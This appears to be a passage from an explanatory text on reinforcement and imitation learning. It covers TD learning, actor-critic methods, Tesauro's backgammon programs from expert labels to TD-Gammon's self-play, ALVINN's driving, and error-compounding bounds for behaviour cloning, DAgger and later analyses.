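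At the start of training, though, the predictions for D and F are both 0.5, so the TD(0) target for E is always 0.5. This target has no variance but a bias of −1/6. On a single visit it is still better than the supervised target, with a squared error of 1/36 against an average of 2/9. More visits reduce the supervised rule's error, because independent noise averages out, but they do not reduce the TD(0) target's bias. If D and F stayed at 0.5, the average of the supervised targets would have the lower expected squared error after more than eight visits in separate walks.

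The predictions for D and F do not stay at 0.5, because F sometimes leads straight to G, where the outcome is real. Once the prediction for F is more accurate, so is the target for E. Barto compares bootstrapping to the blind being led by the "slightly less blind", since each target includes a little more information about what actually happened than the prediction it corrects. However, the last prediction has to be corrected toward the final result. Sutton pointed out that Samuel's program never did this with its score for the last position of a game.

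TD(0) also passes corrections back slowly. On the first pass through the hand-worked walk, it changed only F. Repeating the same walk raises E by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 on the second pass, and D changes for the first time on the third, by 0.0005. In an episode of 100 different situations, the first prediction could not change until the hundredth pass. This delay does no harm when the program repeats the data until the predictions settle, but it is a handicap when each walk appears only once, which is one reason why λ = 0.3 did better there.

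Another remedy Sutton suggested for recorded data is to work backwards from the end of each sequence. F would move toward the outcome first, then E toward F's new value, and so on, so the correction would reach the start in a single pass. The program would have to wait for the episode to finish and store all of it, so it would lose the memory saving. A trace avoids that, but it weakens with distance. With λ = 0.9, a prediction 100 steps back gets less than 0.00003 of the correction.

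### The pole balancer

TD learning helped a program make decisions five years before Sutton's paper. *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983) described a system that learned to balance a pole hinged to a movable cart. At each step, the system pushed the cart left or right with a fixed force. Its only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell too far or the cart hit the end of the track. As the system improved, it made more decisions before each failure, which made credit assignment harder.

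The system had two parts, which researchers now call the actor and the critic. The actor chose the pushes, and the critic learned to predict failure. Sutton developed the critic's learning rule as part of his doctoral thesis at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984). The rule computes what Sutton later called the TD error, which in the notation for value is

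δ_t = r_{t+1} + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Here r_{t+1} is the reward that follows the action at step t, and γ is the discount factor. Both parts learn from the same number. The critic uses it to correct its prediction, and the actor uses it to make the last action more or less likely.

Suppose failure gives a reward of −1, γ is close enough to 1 to ignore, and the critic predicts −0.2 for a slight tilt and −0.8 for a steep one. A push that takes the pole from slight to steep produces a TD error of −0.6, so the actor becomes less likely to repeat it, even though the pole has not fallen. A push that brings the pole back from steep to slight produces +0.6, although the environment never gives a positive reward. If the pole falls from the steep tilt, the error is only −1 + 0.8 = −0.2, so the final push gets less blame than the one that made the tilt steep.

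Barto describes the same shift for a reward that arrives only at the end of a task. On the first success, the only TD error occurs when the reward arrives. On later successes, that error shrinks and a new one appears a step earlier. Over many trials, the errors move back toward the beginning of the task. He notes that dopamine neurons in monkeys show a similar pattern while the animals learn a sequence of movements that ends in food.

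Rosen, Goodwin and Vidal reran the pole balancer with and without its critic in *Learning by State Recurrence Detection*. They averaged ten runs of 100 attempts each, with a limit of 500,000 steps per attempt. After 100 attempts, the actor alone kept the pole up for an average of 1,578 steps. With the critic, it averaged 131,297 steps, about 83 times as many. The actor already had an eligibility trace, so the gain came from the critic's moment-to-moment evaluations.

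Their own method did better still, averaging more than 400,000 steps. It had no critic but rewarded the actor whenever the system returned to a state it had visited earlier in the same attempt, with more reward for a quicker return. However, this method depends on knowing that returning to earlier states is a good sign, whereas using a critic required no such knowledge of the task. Returning is a good sign in balancing, where the aim is to keep avoiding failure, but not in driving to a destination, where returning to the same junction wastes time.

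A third possibility was to copy a controller that already worked. Rosen and colleagues give Widrow and Smith's ADALINE controller as an example. They describe the pole problem as extremely difficult for a learner that has neither a controller to copy nor prior knowledge of how the cart and pole move. Labels were a practical option for this task if someone had already built a good controller, and the critic was useful because it did not need one.

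### The same trade-off in advantage estimates

If the critic's values are correct, the average TD error after an action equals the action's advantage. On the drive to the station, the junction has a value of 0.7 and the ring road has a value of 0.8, so the driver can credit her choice with +0.1 as soon as she turns. She no longer needs about 40 mornings on each road to judge the choice, but she does need to know the ring road's value, which she can learn only from mornings that ended at the station.

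A program can rely less on its value estimates while they are still poor. *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*, by Barto, Sutton and Watkins, describes waiting n steps, adding up the discounted rewards received, and using the value estimate only for the rewards that come after. With a larger n, the target includes more real rewards and more of their noise, and depends less on the value estimate.

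Generalized advantage estimation, which many reinforcement-learning programs use today, blends all these choices with a λ that works much as Sutton's did:

A_t = δ_t + (γλ) δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

With λ = 0, the estimate is a single TD error, which has little noise but includes any error in the critic's next prediction. With λ = 1, the later predictions cancel, just as the daily changes in the rain forecast added up to one error, leaving the observed return minus V(s_t), the estimate used in REINFORCE with a baseline. In a textbook passage quoted in the lecture slides *Being Actor-Critic*, Sutton and Barto do not count that method as actor-critic, because it uses the value estimate only as a baseline and never as a target. They write that only bootstrapping introduces bias and a lasting dependence on how well the network can represent the values. Programmers usually choose a λ between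 0 and 1 by experiment, often about 0.95.

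## Backgammon taught by expert scores and by self-play

Samuel's work on checkers did not settle whether a program learns more from masters' moves or from its own play. Gerald Tesauro compared the two in backgammon. Between 1987 and 1995, at the University of Illinois and later at IBM, he trained neural networks first on scores he gave to moves, then on records of the moves he chose, and finally on the results of games a network played against itself.

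Backgammon is a race in which two players roll dice and move their pieces in opposite directions along a track. A player who lands on a lone enemy piece (a blot) hits it and sends it back to the far end of the board. Two or more pieces on the same point block the opponent. The first player to remove all their pieces wins, and the win counts double (a gammon) if the opponent has not removed any. There are 21 possible rolls and about 20 legal moves for each. Looking several turns ahead was too slow for the computers of the time, so programs had to rely on judging positions. A game between competent players lasts 50 to 60 turns, so each player makes 25 to 30 decisions before the game produces a result, which also depends on luck.

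### Scores from one expert

*A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon* (Tesauro and Sejnowski, 1987) described a network that scored moves. The network took the position before and after a move as input and produced a number for the move's strength. A conventional program listed the legal moves, and the system played the one with the highest score. Tesauro, a strong player, wrote the labels himself, scoring moves for 3,202 positions from −100 (worst possible) to +100 (best possible).

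He left most moves unscored because no expert could feasibly comment on all of them. In one sample entry, a roll of 6-5 allows seven moves, and he scored only the best move, a fairly strong alternative and a horrible blunder. If the network had trained only on scored moves, it would never have seen some kinds of move. The training program therefore showed it unscored moves 25% of the time for ordinary rolls and 8% of the time for doubles, and gave each a random target between −65 and +35. The average target was slightly negative because a move that an expert does not mention is more likely to be bad than good.

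These invented labels helped a lot. The best network won 59% of its games against Gammontool, a commercial program from Sun Microsystems, while a similar network trained without the invented labels won 45%. Tesauro later estimated that human beginners win about 40% against Gammontool, decent intermediate players 60% and experts 75%.

Labelling positions from ordinary play was not enough either, because the same few principles kept coming up, and the network learned those too strongly and missed the rarer ones. Tesauro and Sejnowski's longer account, *A Parallel Network that Learns to Play Backgammon* (1989), lists what went into the training set. About 1,250 positions came from textbooks and 1,000 from games Tesauro played against himself. Another 800 were positions that the network had handled badly in its own games, and Tesauro constructed about 150 by hand to correct particular mistakes.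 The 800 gave the network labels for situations that its own play led to, which expert games alone would not have provided.

Correcting one mistake could take many labels. In one position, White was far behind and had to hit a blot to have any real chance of winning. The network scored the hit at 0.95 out of 1 and a quieter move at 0.98. The quiet move would have been right if no hit had been possible. Adding the position to the training set with a large negative score for the quiet move did not help, because many other examples gave high scores to moves of that type. Tesauro and Sejnowski had to add about 20 similar positions to correct the mistake. The scores recorded how good a move was but not why, and the network scored each move separately from the alternatives.

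More labels of the same kind would probably have helped little. A network trained on half the positions won 58% of its games against Gammontool, and the same network trained on all of them won 57%, with an uncertainty of about five points in each figure. The way the input described the board mattered more. The network won only 41% without its precomputed features, such as the chance that the opponent would hit a blot.

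Tesauro also played a 20-game match against a version of the network and lost 11–9. His analysis showed that the network had been very lucky. It had made at least one potentially fatal blunder in nine of the games and still won five of them. Tesauro and Sejnowski estimated that it would win only 35–40% of games against an expert in the long run.

Even a low rate of blunders affects many games, because each game takes many decisions. If a player makes 27 decisions in a game, and each has an independent 2.2% chance of being a blunder, 45% of games will contain at least one blunder. Tesauro and Sejnowski thought that more hand-made examples would fix many of the blunders, but that subtler errors of timing might need an impossibly large number of examples.

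### Recording choices instead of scores

A year later, in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*, Tesauro gave two reasons for abandoning scores. First, scoring took too much labour. An expert would have to score every alternative, including the many not worth considering, because a network that sees no bad moves tends to score everything highly. Second, and he thought more important, experts in many fields do not think in absolute scores. A backgammon player compares the best few moves and picks one, so it is more natural to record that choice.

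The training data came from 400 games in which Tesauro had played both sides. The records contained only his chosen move in each position. The program paired the position after his move with the position after each other legal move, and trained the network to pick the better of the two. A position with about 20 legal moves produced nearly 40 training examples, because each pair was shown in both orders. Samuel had used masters' moves in checkers in much the same way.

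A network that only compares pairs of positions might rank them inconsistently, for example A above B, B above C, and C above A. Tesauro prevented this by building the network from two identical halves. Each half reduced one position to a single number, and the output depended on which number was larger, so the comparisons were always consistent. After training, one half could score positions on its own, although it had not been trained on target scores.

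Tesauro trained networks of the old and new kinds on the same positions and tested how often each chose the same move as he had. In the largest and most difficult category, agreement rose from 58% with the old kind to 65% with the new. It rose by about six points in two of the four endgame categories and hardly changed in the other two. The new network for the main category had about 300 weights, compared with 8,000 in the old one.

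The complete system won 64% of games against Gammontool, up from 59%, and 42% against Tesauro himself, up from an estimated 35%. The 35% comes from only 100 games, so the improvement against him could be luck. The improvement against Gammontool is based on 2,500 games in total and is about twice its standard error.

Serious blunders, which had occurred about once every two games, became rarer and easier to explain. Tesauro thought that some of this improvement might have come from dropping the random targets rather than from the comparisons. He was also surprised that hidden units, the intermediate layer that lets a network represent interactions between features, did not improve the new networks at all, and he could not explain why.

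Tesauro then built Neurogammon, a complete program trained on expert data. *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad* (Tesauro, 1989) reports that it won all five of its matches at the first Computer Olympiad in London, becoming the first learning program to win a tournament. Hand-labelled decisions were then the most successful way yet found to train a backgammon program. Two years earlier, Tesauro and Sejnowski had written that learning from results was a much less efficient way to reach a high level than learning from a teacher, partly because a teacher provides more and better information. They added that a student who learns only from a teacher can't surpass the teacher, except perhaps in thoroughness and endurance.

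### Learning from its own games

In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro (1992) then tried a method that used no expert moves. A network estimated each side's chances of winning, with separate outputs for gammons, and used those estimates to choose moves for both sides. The TD(λ) rule updated the network's weights after each turn and again when the game ended. The network's only inputs were the number of pieces on each point and whose turn it was.

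Tesauro did not expect useful results. With its initial random weights, the network chose the right move about 5% of the time and won 1% of games against Gammontool. Its first games lasted hundreds or thousands of turns. There was no theoretical guarantee that its predictions would converge, because every change in them also changed its moves and therefore the results it had to predict.

The largest self-taught network, with 40 hidden units, trained on 200,000 games and won 66.2% against Gammontool. Tesauro also used comparison training to teach networks with the same board description from more than 15,000 positions labelled with his own choices. The best of these won 59.4% against Gammontool. In 10,000 games between the two, the self-taught network won 55%, a margin of about ten times the standard error, so luck can't explain it. The self-taught network also matched Neurogammon, which used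 hand-made features.

Allen Newell had doubted that a program could learn from whole-game results in the time available. An IBM workstation got through the 200,000 games in two weeks, at about six seconds per game. One of Samuel's practice games could take half an hour, and at that rate 200,000 games would have taken more than 11 years. The self-taught network still got very little information from each result, but each game now took much less time.

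Longer episodes also did not require many more training games. Tesauro had first trained networks on simple endgames of about 14 turns and on races of about 20. Both tasks took tens of thousands of games to learn, about as many as the smaller networks needed for the whole game. The whole-game network played the early stages well and the final race badly, although moves in the race are closest to the result. Tesauro concluded that the way the network represented positions mattered more than how far they were from the end of the game.

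### Why self-play overtook the labels

At 50 turns each, the 200,000 games of self-play contain 10 million positions, several hundred times as many as Tesauro had labelled. If a player took ten seconds to choose each move, recording 10 million choices would take about 28,000 hours. The experiment therefore shows that self-play could supply far more positions than one person could label, but not that a position from self-play teaches more than a labelled one.

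Expert labels worked very well for small tasks. In the simplest endgame, where both players are only removing pieces, a computer can calculate the exact chance of winning and so find the best move. Networks trained on about 1,700 of Tesauro's choices found that move more often than most self-taught networks, which matched them only when they had many hidden units. In longer races, the networks trained on his choices also agreed with him slightly more often than the self-taught networks did. Tesauro noted that this test favoured them, because they could learn his habits as well as his good judgement.

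The same was true of 500 positions from the main part of the game. The networks trained on Tesauro's choices agreed with him more often than the self-taught ones, yet they won fewer games. Tesauro suggested that copying an expert could lead a program into situations it did not know how to handle. His style emphasized blocking, and the networks that learned it often reached complicated positions that they then misjudged. The self-taught networks preferred running and tactical fights. Their style was less like an expert's, but they had practised the positions it led to. This problem is called distribution shift, and it can make a program play worse even though it agrees with the expert more often.

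The self-taught network's estimates of the chance of winning were typically wrong by about 10%, although the best move and the next best often differed by 1% or less. It could still choose well because the positions that a player can reach from the same roll look much alike, so its errors on them tended to be similar and largely cancelled when it compared moves. Choosing a move requires only the order of the values, which is also all that comparison training was meant to teach. Tesauro gives an example in which two moves have true winning chances of 0.846 and 0.840. A network that estimates them at 0.842 and 0.843 picks the wrong move despite its small errors, whereas estimates of 0.719 and 0.621 lead to the right one.

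### Hand-made features and play against masters

The strongest programs still relied heavily on human knowledge. In the conference version of *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro describes adding Neurogammon's features, which measured things that expert players consider important, to the input of a self-taught network. This network had 80 hidden units and trained for more than a month on over 300,000 games. It won nearly 60% of games against Neurogammon, although both had the same features. The following table compares the results against Gammontool.

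| Training signal | Amount of training data | Wins against Gammontool |
|---|---|---|
| Scored moves, with features | 3,202 positions | 59% |
| Expert's choices, 1988 networks | 400 games | 64% |
| Expert's choices, raw board only | over 15,000 positions | 59.4% |
| Neurogammon: expert data, with features | recorded expert games | 65% |
| Self-play, raw board only | 200,000 games | 66.2% |
| Self-play, with features | over 300,000 games | 73% |

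The self-taught networks with features became the program TD-Gammon. In *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play*, Tesauro rates the version without features as a strong intermediate player and the later version with features as close to the best players in the world. Experts no longer had to label moves, but their ideas about what matters in a position still helped the network a good deal.

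*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports three sets of games against leading players. Version 1.0 of TD-Gammon lost 13 points over 51 games, about a quarter of a point per game. Version 2.0, which had trained for longer and looked one turn further ahead, lost 7 points over 38 games. Version 2.1 lost a single point over 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion. Backgammon involves too much luck for a few dozen games to rank players precisely, but Robertie and another leading expert, Kit Woolsey, also studied the program's moves and rated it very highly. Woolsey thought its judgement of positions was far better than his own.

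Boyan reproduced the method in a thesis, confirming Tesauro's results, and took second place at the 1992 Computer Olympiad with a program that divided the work among several networks. According to *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002), TD-Gammon with a shallow search by then played better than any human, and at least two other self-taught programs appeared to do so too.

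TD-Gammon also showed that some expert labels would probably have been wrong. For about 30 years, nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by moving one piece to a valuable but exposed point, a play called slotting. In 1992 Robertie published an analysis in which TD-Gammon rated splitting the two rearmost pieces higher. Some leading players tried this and did well in tournaments, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from competition. In a training set of earlier expert games, nearly every example of these openings would have shown the older move.

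Robertie's analysis used rollouts, in which a computer plays out each candidate position thousands of times with different dice and averages the results. This Monte Carlo estimate labels a single decision by its consequences, but it is reliable only if the program plays the later moves well enough. The tournament results gave some independent support for the change. Tesauro writes that experts had come to trust TD-Gammon's rollouts almost without exception, so players who might once have labelled moves to train a program were now using rollouts to check their own play.

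### How much of the success was due to the game

Pollack and Blair (1998) argued in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* that TD learning was not the main reason for this success. They trained a similar network with a method that assigned no credit to individual moves. The network started with all 3,980 weights at zero and repeatedly played a short match against a copy with small random changes. If the copy won clearly, they moved the original's weights 5% of the way toward the copy's. They played games in pairs with the same dice to reduce the effect of luck. The method used only the results of whole matches, much like the evolution strategies that others later tried on Atari games.

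After 100,000 rounds, the network won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a program Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. Pollack and Blair's best network won about 45%. They believed that this was close to the level of Tesauro's 1992 networks and that the success was due mainly to backgammon itself and to self-play.

Their explanation is that a backgammon game usually stays undecided for a long time. They replayed positions from the network's games with many different dice rolls and found that each player's chance of winning usually stayed between about 15% and 85% until the two sides had passed each other, so almost every decision could still affect the result. In a game such as Monopoly, an early advantage grows, and a player who has already lost can learn little from later moves. Self-play also provides an opponent of equal strength, so winning and losing both remain likely. When Pollack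 and Blair trained against a fixed opponent instead, learning slowed once the opponent became too easy, and it started slowly if the opponent was too strong.

Pollack and Blair could not test Tesauro's networks directly, but Tesauro tested them against Pubeval himself and reported the results in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (1998). His 1992 network with the same number of hidden units as Pollack and Blair's won 55.7% of its games, and his largest won 60.2%. He estimated that the gap between 56% and Pollack and Blair's 40–45% was worth 400 to 550 points in the rating system used for human tournaments, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one.

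Tesauro suggested that random changes had found only simple rules, such as that a blot is bad wherever it stands. Pubeval also just added up features, so a network that had learned how features interact should have been able to beat it. When he repeated the experiment, his best network reached 41% and stopped improving while its weights were still so small that the hidden units contributed nothing beyond a weighted sum.

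A method that learned only from match results progressed from almost no wins to 40%, so backgammon must be unusually easy to learn from results. The TD networks did much better with a similar design, so the learning method mattered too. Tesauro had already pointed out that dice help by leading the program into varied positions, ensuring that even random games end, and making the chance of winning change smoothly from one position to the next. He expected deterministic games such as chess and Go to need some other source of variety.

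### Playing an expert and watching one

Tesauro's comparison changed both the training signal and the games the network learned from. Wiering, Patist and Mannen (2005), in *Learning to Play Board Games using Temporal Difference Methods*, kept TD learning and changed only which program chose the moves. Their learner played against itself, played against an expert backgammon program, or learned from games the expert played against itself. The expert had trained on more than a million games of self-play. They tested each learner against the expert, with a score of 0.5 meaning equal strength.

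| Training games | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Playing the expert | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Watching the expert | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

Learning by watching the expert's games was two to three times slower, even though those games were of high quality from the start. Wiering and colleagues attribute this to the watcher never trying the moves it rates highest. If it overrates a bad move that experts never make, nothing in the recorded games corrects the mistake. A learner that chooses its own moves soon plays the bad move and can correct its rating when the value of its position falls.

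The disadvantage mostly disappeared with more training. In longer runs of up to 200,000 games, all three methods came close to the expert's level. Learning from recorded games could also take less computation. A program that generates its own games must evaluate about 16 possible positions at each turn, while one that reads a record evaluates only the position that occurred. Wiering and colleagues estimated that this would save 94% of the computation, which could more than make up for slower learning. Their own programs that learned by watching the expert did not get this saving, because the expert was still choosing its moves during training.

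Wiering and colleagues also tried training on the expert's evaluations of positions instead of the learner's own predictions. Tesauro had found it too laborious to evaluate every position by hand, but a program could do it automatically. The evaluations helped most early in training. After 500 games, the watcher scored 0.22 with them and 0.01 without, and the self-playing learner scored 0.33 instead of 0.20. After 10,000 games, the watcher scored 0.46 instead of 0.43, and the self-playing learner scored 0.46 either way.

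## Driving by imitation and the growth of small errors

Steering a car suits behaviour cloning because the labels are easy to collect and nearly always correct. Few people play backgammon as well as Tesauro, but most adults can steer a car, and a machine can record every turn of the wheel as they drive. Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University tried behaviour cloning in the late 1980s with a neural network called ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which steered a converted Chevrolet van.

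### Five minutes of human driving

The first version of ALVINN learned from simulated images of roads rather than from a driver. Pomerleau, in *ALVINN*, paired each image with the correct steering direction. A computer took about six hours to generate 1,200 images, and training took another 45 minutes. The network could then drive a van at 3.5 miles per hour along a 400-metre path through woods. It often did badly on real roads that differed from the simulated ones, for example where they curved more sharply.

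Pomerleau, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, replaced the simulation with a human driver. The network took in a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and had five hidden units and 30 output units, which covered the steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. As the person drove, the training program adjusted the weights to bring the output closer to the driver's steering direction.

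Pomerleau faced the problem that Barto and Dietterich describe. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings contained no examples of returning there. More recordings of good driving would not have fixed this distribution shift. A driver could have swerved on purpose, but the program would have recorded the swerve as well as the recovery.

Pomerleau generated the missing examples. His program produced 14 more images from each camera image by shifting the picture sideways, as if the van were up to 1.75 metres left or right of its real position. It shifted nearby parts of the road further than distant ones to keep the perspective right. It also corrected the label, so that if the van appeared too far to the right, the new label was a direction further left than the one the driver had chosen.

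Long straight stretches caused a different problem, because many similar images in a row could train the network to steer straight ahead everywhere. The program therefore kept a store of 200 images and replaced 15 at a time. It removed the ten on which the network had the lowest error and another five chosen at random. The random removals gradually cleared out any images recorded while the driver was briefly steering the wrong way.

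The network needed about 50 rounds of this, or five minutes of human driving at 4 miles per hour. It could then steer at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on parts of the road it had not been trained on. Pomerleau trained separate networks for a dirt road, a cycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway. They drove for up to half a mile, until the road ended or they reached a difficult junction. At top speed and 25 images a second, half a mile takes about 2,250 steering decisions.

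Fifty recorded images, expanded to 750, were enough for a task with a long horizon, and all a person had to do was drive. However, the method worked because Pomerleau could calculate how the road would look from a metre to one side and how to steer back. It is much harder to calculate what a driver would see, and should do, after misjudging a gap in traffic.

### How one mistake becomes many

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how quickly small errors can add up when a program has no examples of recovery. Suppose that a copier disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations that the expert's own driving leads to, averaged over an episode of T steps. Each step costs between 0 and 1. Until its first mistake, the copier is in situations that the expert would also have reached, so the chances of a first mistake at each of the T steps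 add up to at most Tε. After that mistake it may be anywhere. At worst it pays 1 at every remaining step, and there are at most T of those. If J is the expected total cost of an episode, then

J(copier) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

As an example, take a copier that errs with probability 0.001 at each step. Once it has left the road it never gets back, and it pays 1 at that step and at every later one. The chance that it is off the road at step t is 1 − 0.999^t. Adding this up over all the steps gives an expected cost of

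T − 999 (1 − 0.999^T)

| | T = 100 | T = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Never recovers | 4.9 | 18.8 |
| Recovers at once | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Upper bound, T²ε | 10 | 40 |

Doubling the length of the drive nearly quadruples the expected time off the road for a copier that never recovers from an error, but only doubles it for one that recovers at once. On a run of 2,250 decisions, like ALVINN's half mile, a copier with this error rate that cannot recover would stay on the road for the whole run about one time in ten.

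The bound can't be improved much without further assumptions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. The program is wrong with probability ε when given the correct previous item, but at test time it uses its own previous prediction instead. With ε = 0.001, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 4.7 mistakes in a sequence of 100, compared with 0.1 if the program were always given the correct previous item.

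Ross and colleagues also proved a better bound for cases in which recovery is possible. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The bound is then

J(copier) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

If the expert can get back to the middle of the road within a few steps, u is a small number that does not depend on T. If one wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. The symbol ε also now means the copier's error rate in the situations its own driving leads to, and recordings of the expert provide no way to measure or reduce that rate.

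### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed a way to get labels for those situations. They called it DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. The expert drives, and the program records each situation and the expert's action.
2. The program trains a policy on these records by ordinary supervised learning.
3. The policy drives. For every situation it reaches, the expert gives the action that the expert would have taken there.
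4. The program adds the new labels to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the pooled data.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat for a fixed number of rounds, and the program keeps the policy that performs best in a final check.

Tesauro and Sejnowski had done something similar by hand when they labelled 800 positions that their backgammon network had played badly. DAgger turned this into a routine with a guarantee. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies has a J no higher than the expert's J plus uTε, plus a constant. ε is the error rate of the best single policy on the pooled situations. It may well be higher than the error rate on the expert's own driving, since the pool includes many odd situations that a simple policy may not fit. The guarantee also assumes unlimited data in each round. With only a few episodes per round, the number of rounds required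 by the proof grows with the square of the horizon.

In practice far fewer were enough. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, where the kart can fall off at any point. A person supplied the correct joystick position for each image. The policy was a weighted sum of the colours in a 25 by 19 pixel image, and it set the steering five times a second. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images.

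When the program trained only on the human's own laps, more laps did not reduce falls. The laps were all very similar, and none showed how to recover. An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which gradually shifts control from the expert to a random mixture of learned policies, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's policy almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. Fifteen laps at five images a second come to about 50 minutes of labelling.

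They found the same pattern in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program that could simulate the consequences of every action. The expert always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so a policy that copied its games often got stuck right up against one, where it had no example of what to do. Training on more of the expert's games did not help, but DAgger's policies reached these spots in later rounds and learned to get past them. The best one travelled an average of 3,030 units per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

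The gain was much smaller in a third test, on reading handwritten words one letter at a time. A program that used the previous letter as a clue, and was always given the correct previous letter during training, got 83.6% of letters right. DAgger raised this to 85.5%. The words averaged about eight letters, and a wrong guess changed only a small part of the next input, so errors had little room to grow.

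DAgger requires more from the human labeller than plain recording does. A driver normally turns the wheel, sees the effect and adjusts. In step 3, the labeller gets no such feedback, because the kart follows the policy's steering commands instead of the labeller's. The labeller also has to stay available throughout training, because every new policy reaches new situations, and old recordings from other drivers are of no use for labelling them. DAgger also requires letting a half-trained policy drive, though in the game the kart just returns to the middle of the track after a fall.

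Ross and colleagues let the expert make some of the driving decisions in early rounds, which keeps the data from filling up with situations that only a very poor policy would reach. This made little difference in the Mario game, where the average was 3,030 units with the expert's help and 2,980 without it.

### A bound that does not grow with the horizon

In 2024, Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed that under certain conditions a longer task does not make plain behaviour cloning perform worse, although the quadratic bound had given researchers a reason to expect it to fail on long tasks. Their analysis covers policies trained with logarithmic loss, which penalizes a policy by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the expert's action. Most language models are trained with the same loss.

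They assume that the learner chooses from a known set of policies, Π, and that this set contains the expert's policy. The same policy applies at every step. The expert is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same situation. Finally, the total reward for an episode is at most R, however long the episode is. A drive to the station with a reward of 1 for catching the train has R = 1 whether it takes 20 decisions or 2,000. If |Π| is the number of policies in the set and n is the number of recorded episodes, the copier's expected return falls short of the expert's by at most about

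R × log|Π| / n

The number of recorded episodes needed to rule out bad policies does not depend on the horizon, whether an episode has ten steps or ten thousand. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate policies and the learner discards any that disagrees with the expert anywhere in the recordings. A policy that would disagree at least once in 1% of episodes survives n recorded episodes with probability 0.99^n. After 986 episodes, the chance that any policy this bad has survived is below 5%.

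This is consistent with T²ε, because Ross and Bagnell take the error rate per step as given, while Foster, Block and Misra take the number of recorded episodes as given. A longer episode gives the copier more chances to go wrong, but it also contains more labels. With n episodes fixed, the error rate per step falls to about log|Π| / (nT). Substituting this for ε in T²ε gives T × log|Π| / n. The remaining T is there because the total cost can be as large as T, and it disappears if the total cost stays below a fixed R.

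The bound grows with the horizon T if the policy has separate parameters for each step. With K options at each step, there are K^T policies, so log|Π| equals T log K. The bound is also weaker for an expert who sometimes acts at random, like the woman who takes the ring road on half of her mornings. A single disagreement no longer rules out a candidate, because a correct policy would also disagree with her some of the time. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the shortfall in this case depends on the square root of log|Π| / n. The horizon still does not appear in the bound, but reducing the error tenfold takes 100 times as many episodes instead of ten times as many.

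Foster, Block and Misra tested the prediction on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and on BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. In both, lengthening the episodes did not significantly increase the gap between the copier and the expert. They also showed that, under the same assumptions, no method that consults the expert during training can do better than behaviour cloning in the worst case.

The racing game, where DAgger clearly did better, did not satisfy the assumptions, so it does not contradict this result. A weighted sum of pixel colours very probably cannot reproduce a person's steering, so the set of policies almost certainly did not contain the expert's. In the Mario game, the expert used information about the game's internal state that the copier never received.

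*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) addresses this case, where no available policy matches the expert. It develops methods that let the learner act during training, so that it trains on situations its own behaviour produces. Sriraman and colleagues note that the mismatch is common in robotics and driving, where a human demonstrator often perceives more than the machine does. The mismatch therefore seems likely to be the norm in driving.

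### Continuous actions

A more basic difficulty is that steering is continuous, while both bounds count how often the copier's action differs from the expert's. If the expert turns the wheel by 10 degrees and the copier turns it by 10.01, that counts as a mistake. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple class of functions that a learner can approximate to within about 1/n from n examples while still having a mistake rate of 100%. Neither bound is useful in that case, because ε = 1. Rounding the angles to whole degrees would make exact agreement possible, but the rounding errors can grow exponentially with the horizon.

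One of their examples, with numbers added, shows how such growth happens. Let x be a car's distance from the centre of the lane and u the steering correction, and suppose that

x_next = ±1.1 x + u

The sign is always plus or always minus, but which one it is cannot be learned from the recordings, because the expert never left the centre. Close to the centre, any smooth policy without randomness or memory behaves approximately like u = kx for some number k. Choosing k = −1.1 cancels the drift completely if the sign is plus, but multiplies the distance by 2.2 at every step if the sign is minus. The safest choice is k = 0, which lets the distance grow by 10% per step in either case. After 50 steps, an error of 1 centimetre has become about 1.2 metres.

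In this example the car drifts away by itself. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that errors can also grow exponentially in systems where disturbances die out whether the expert steers or nobody does. They constructed pairs of systems that look identical in the expert's recordings but need different corrections. A smooth policy that matches the expert in the recorded situations must also react in nearby ones, and in at least one of the two systems its reactions make errors grow.

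When the policy acts for T steps, its error is then at least a constant times 1.05^T times its error on the recordings, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. This lower bound applies to any method that learns only from the recordings and produces a policy of this simple kind, including methods that also know the rewards.
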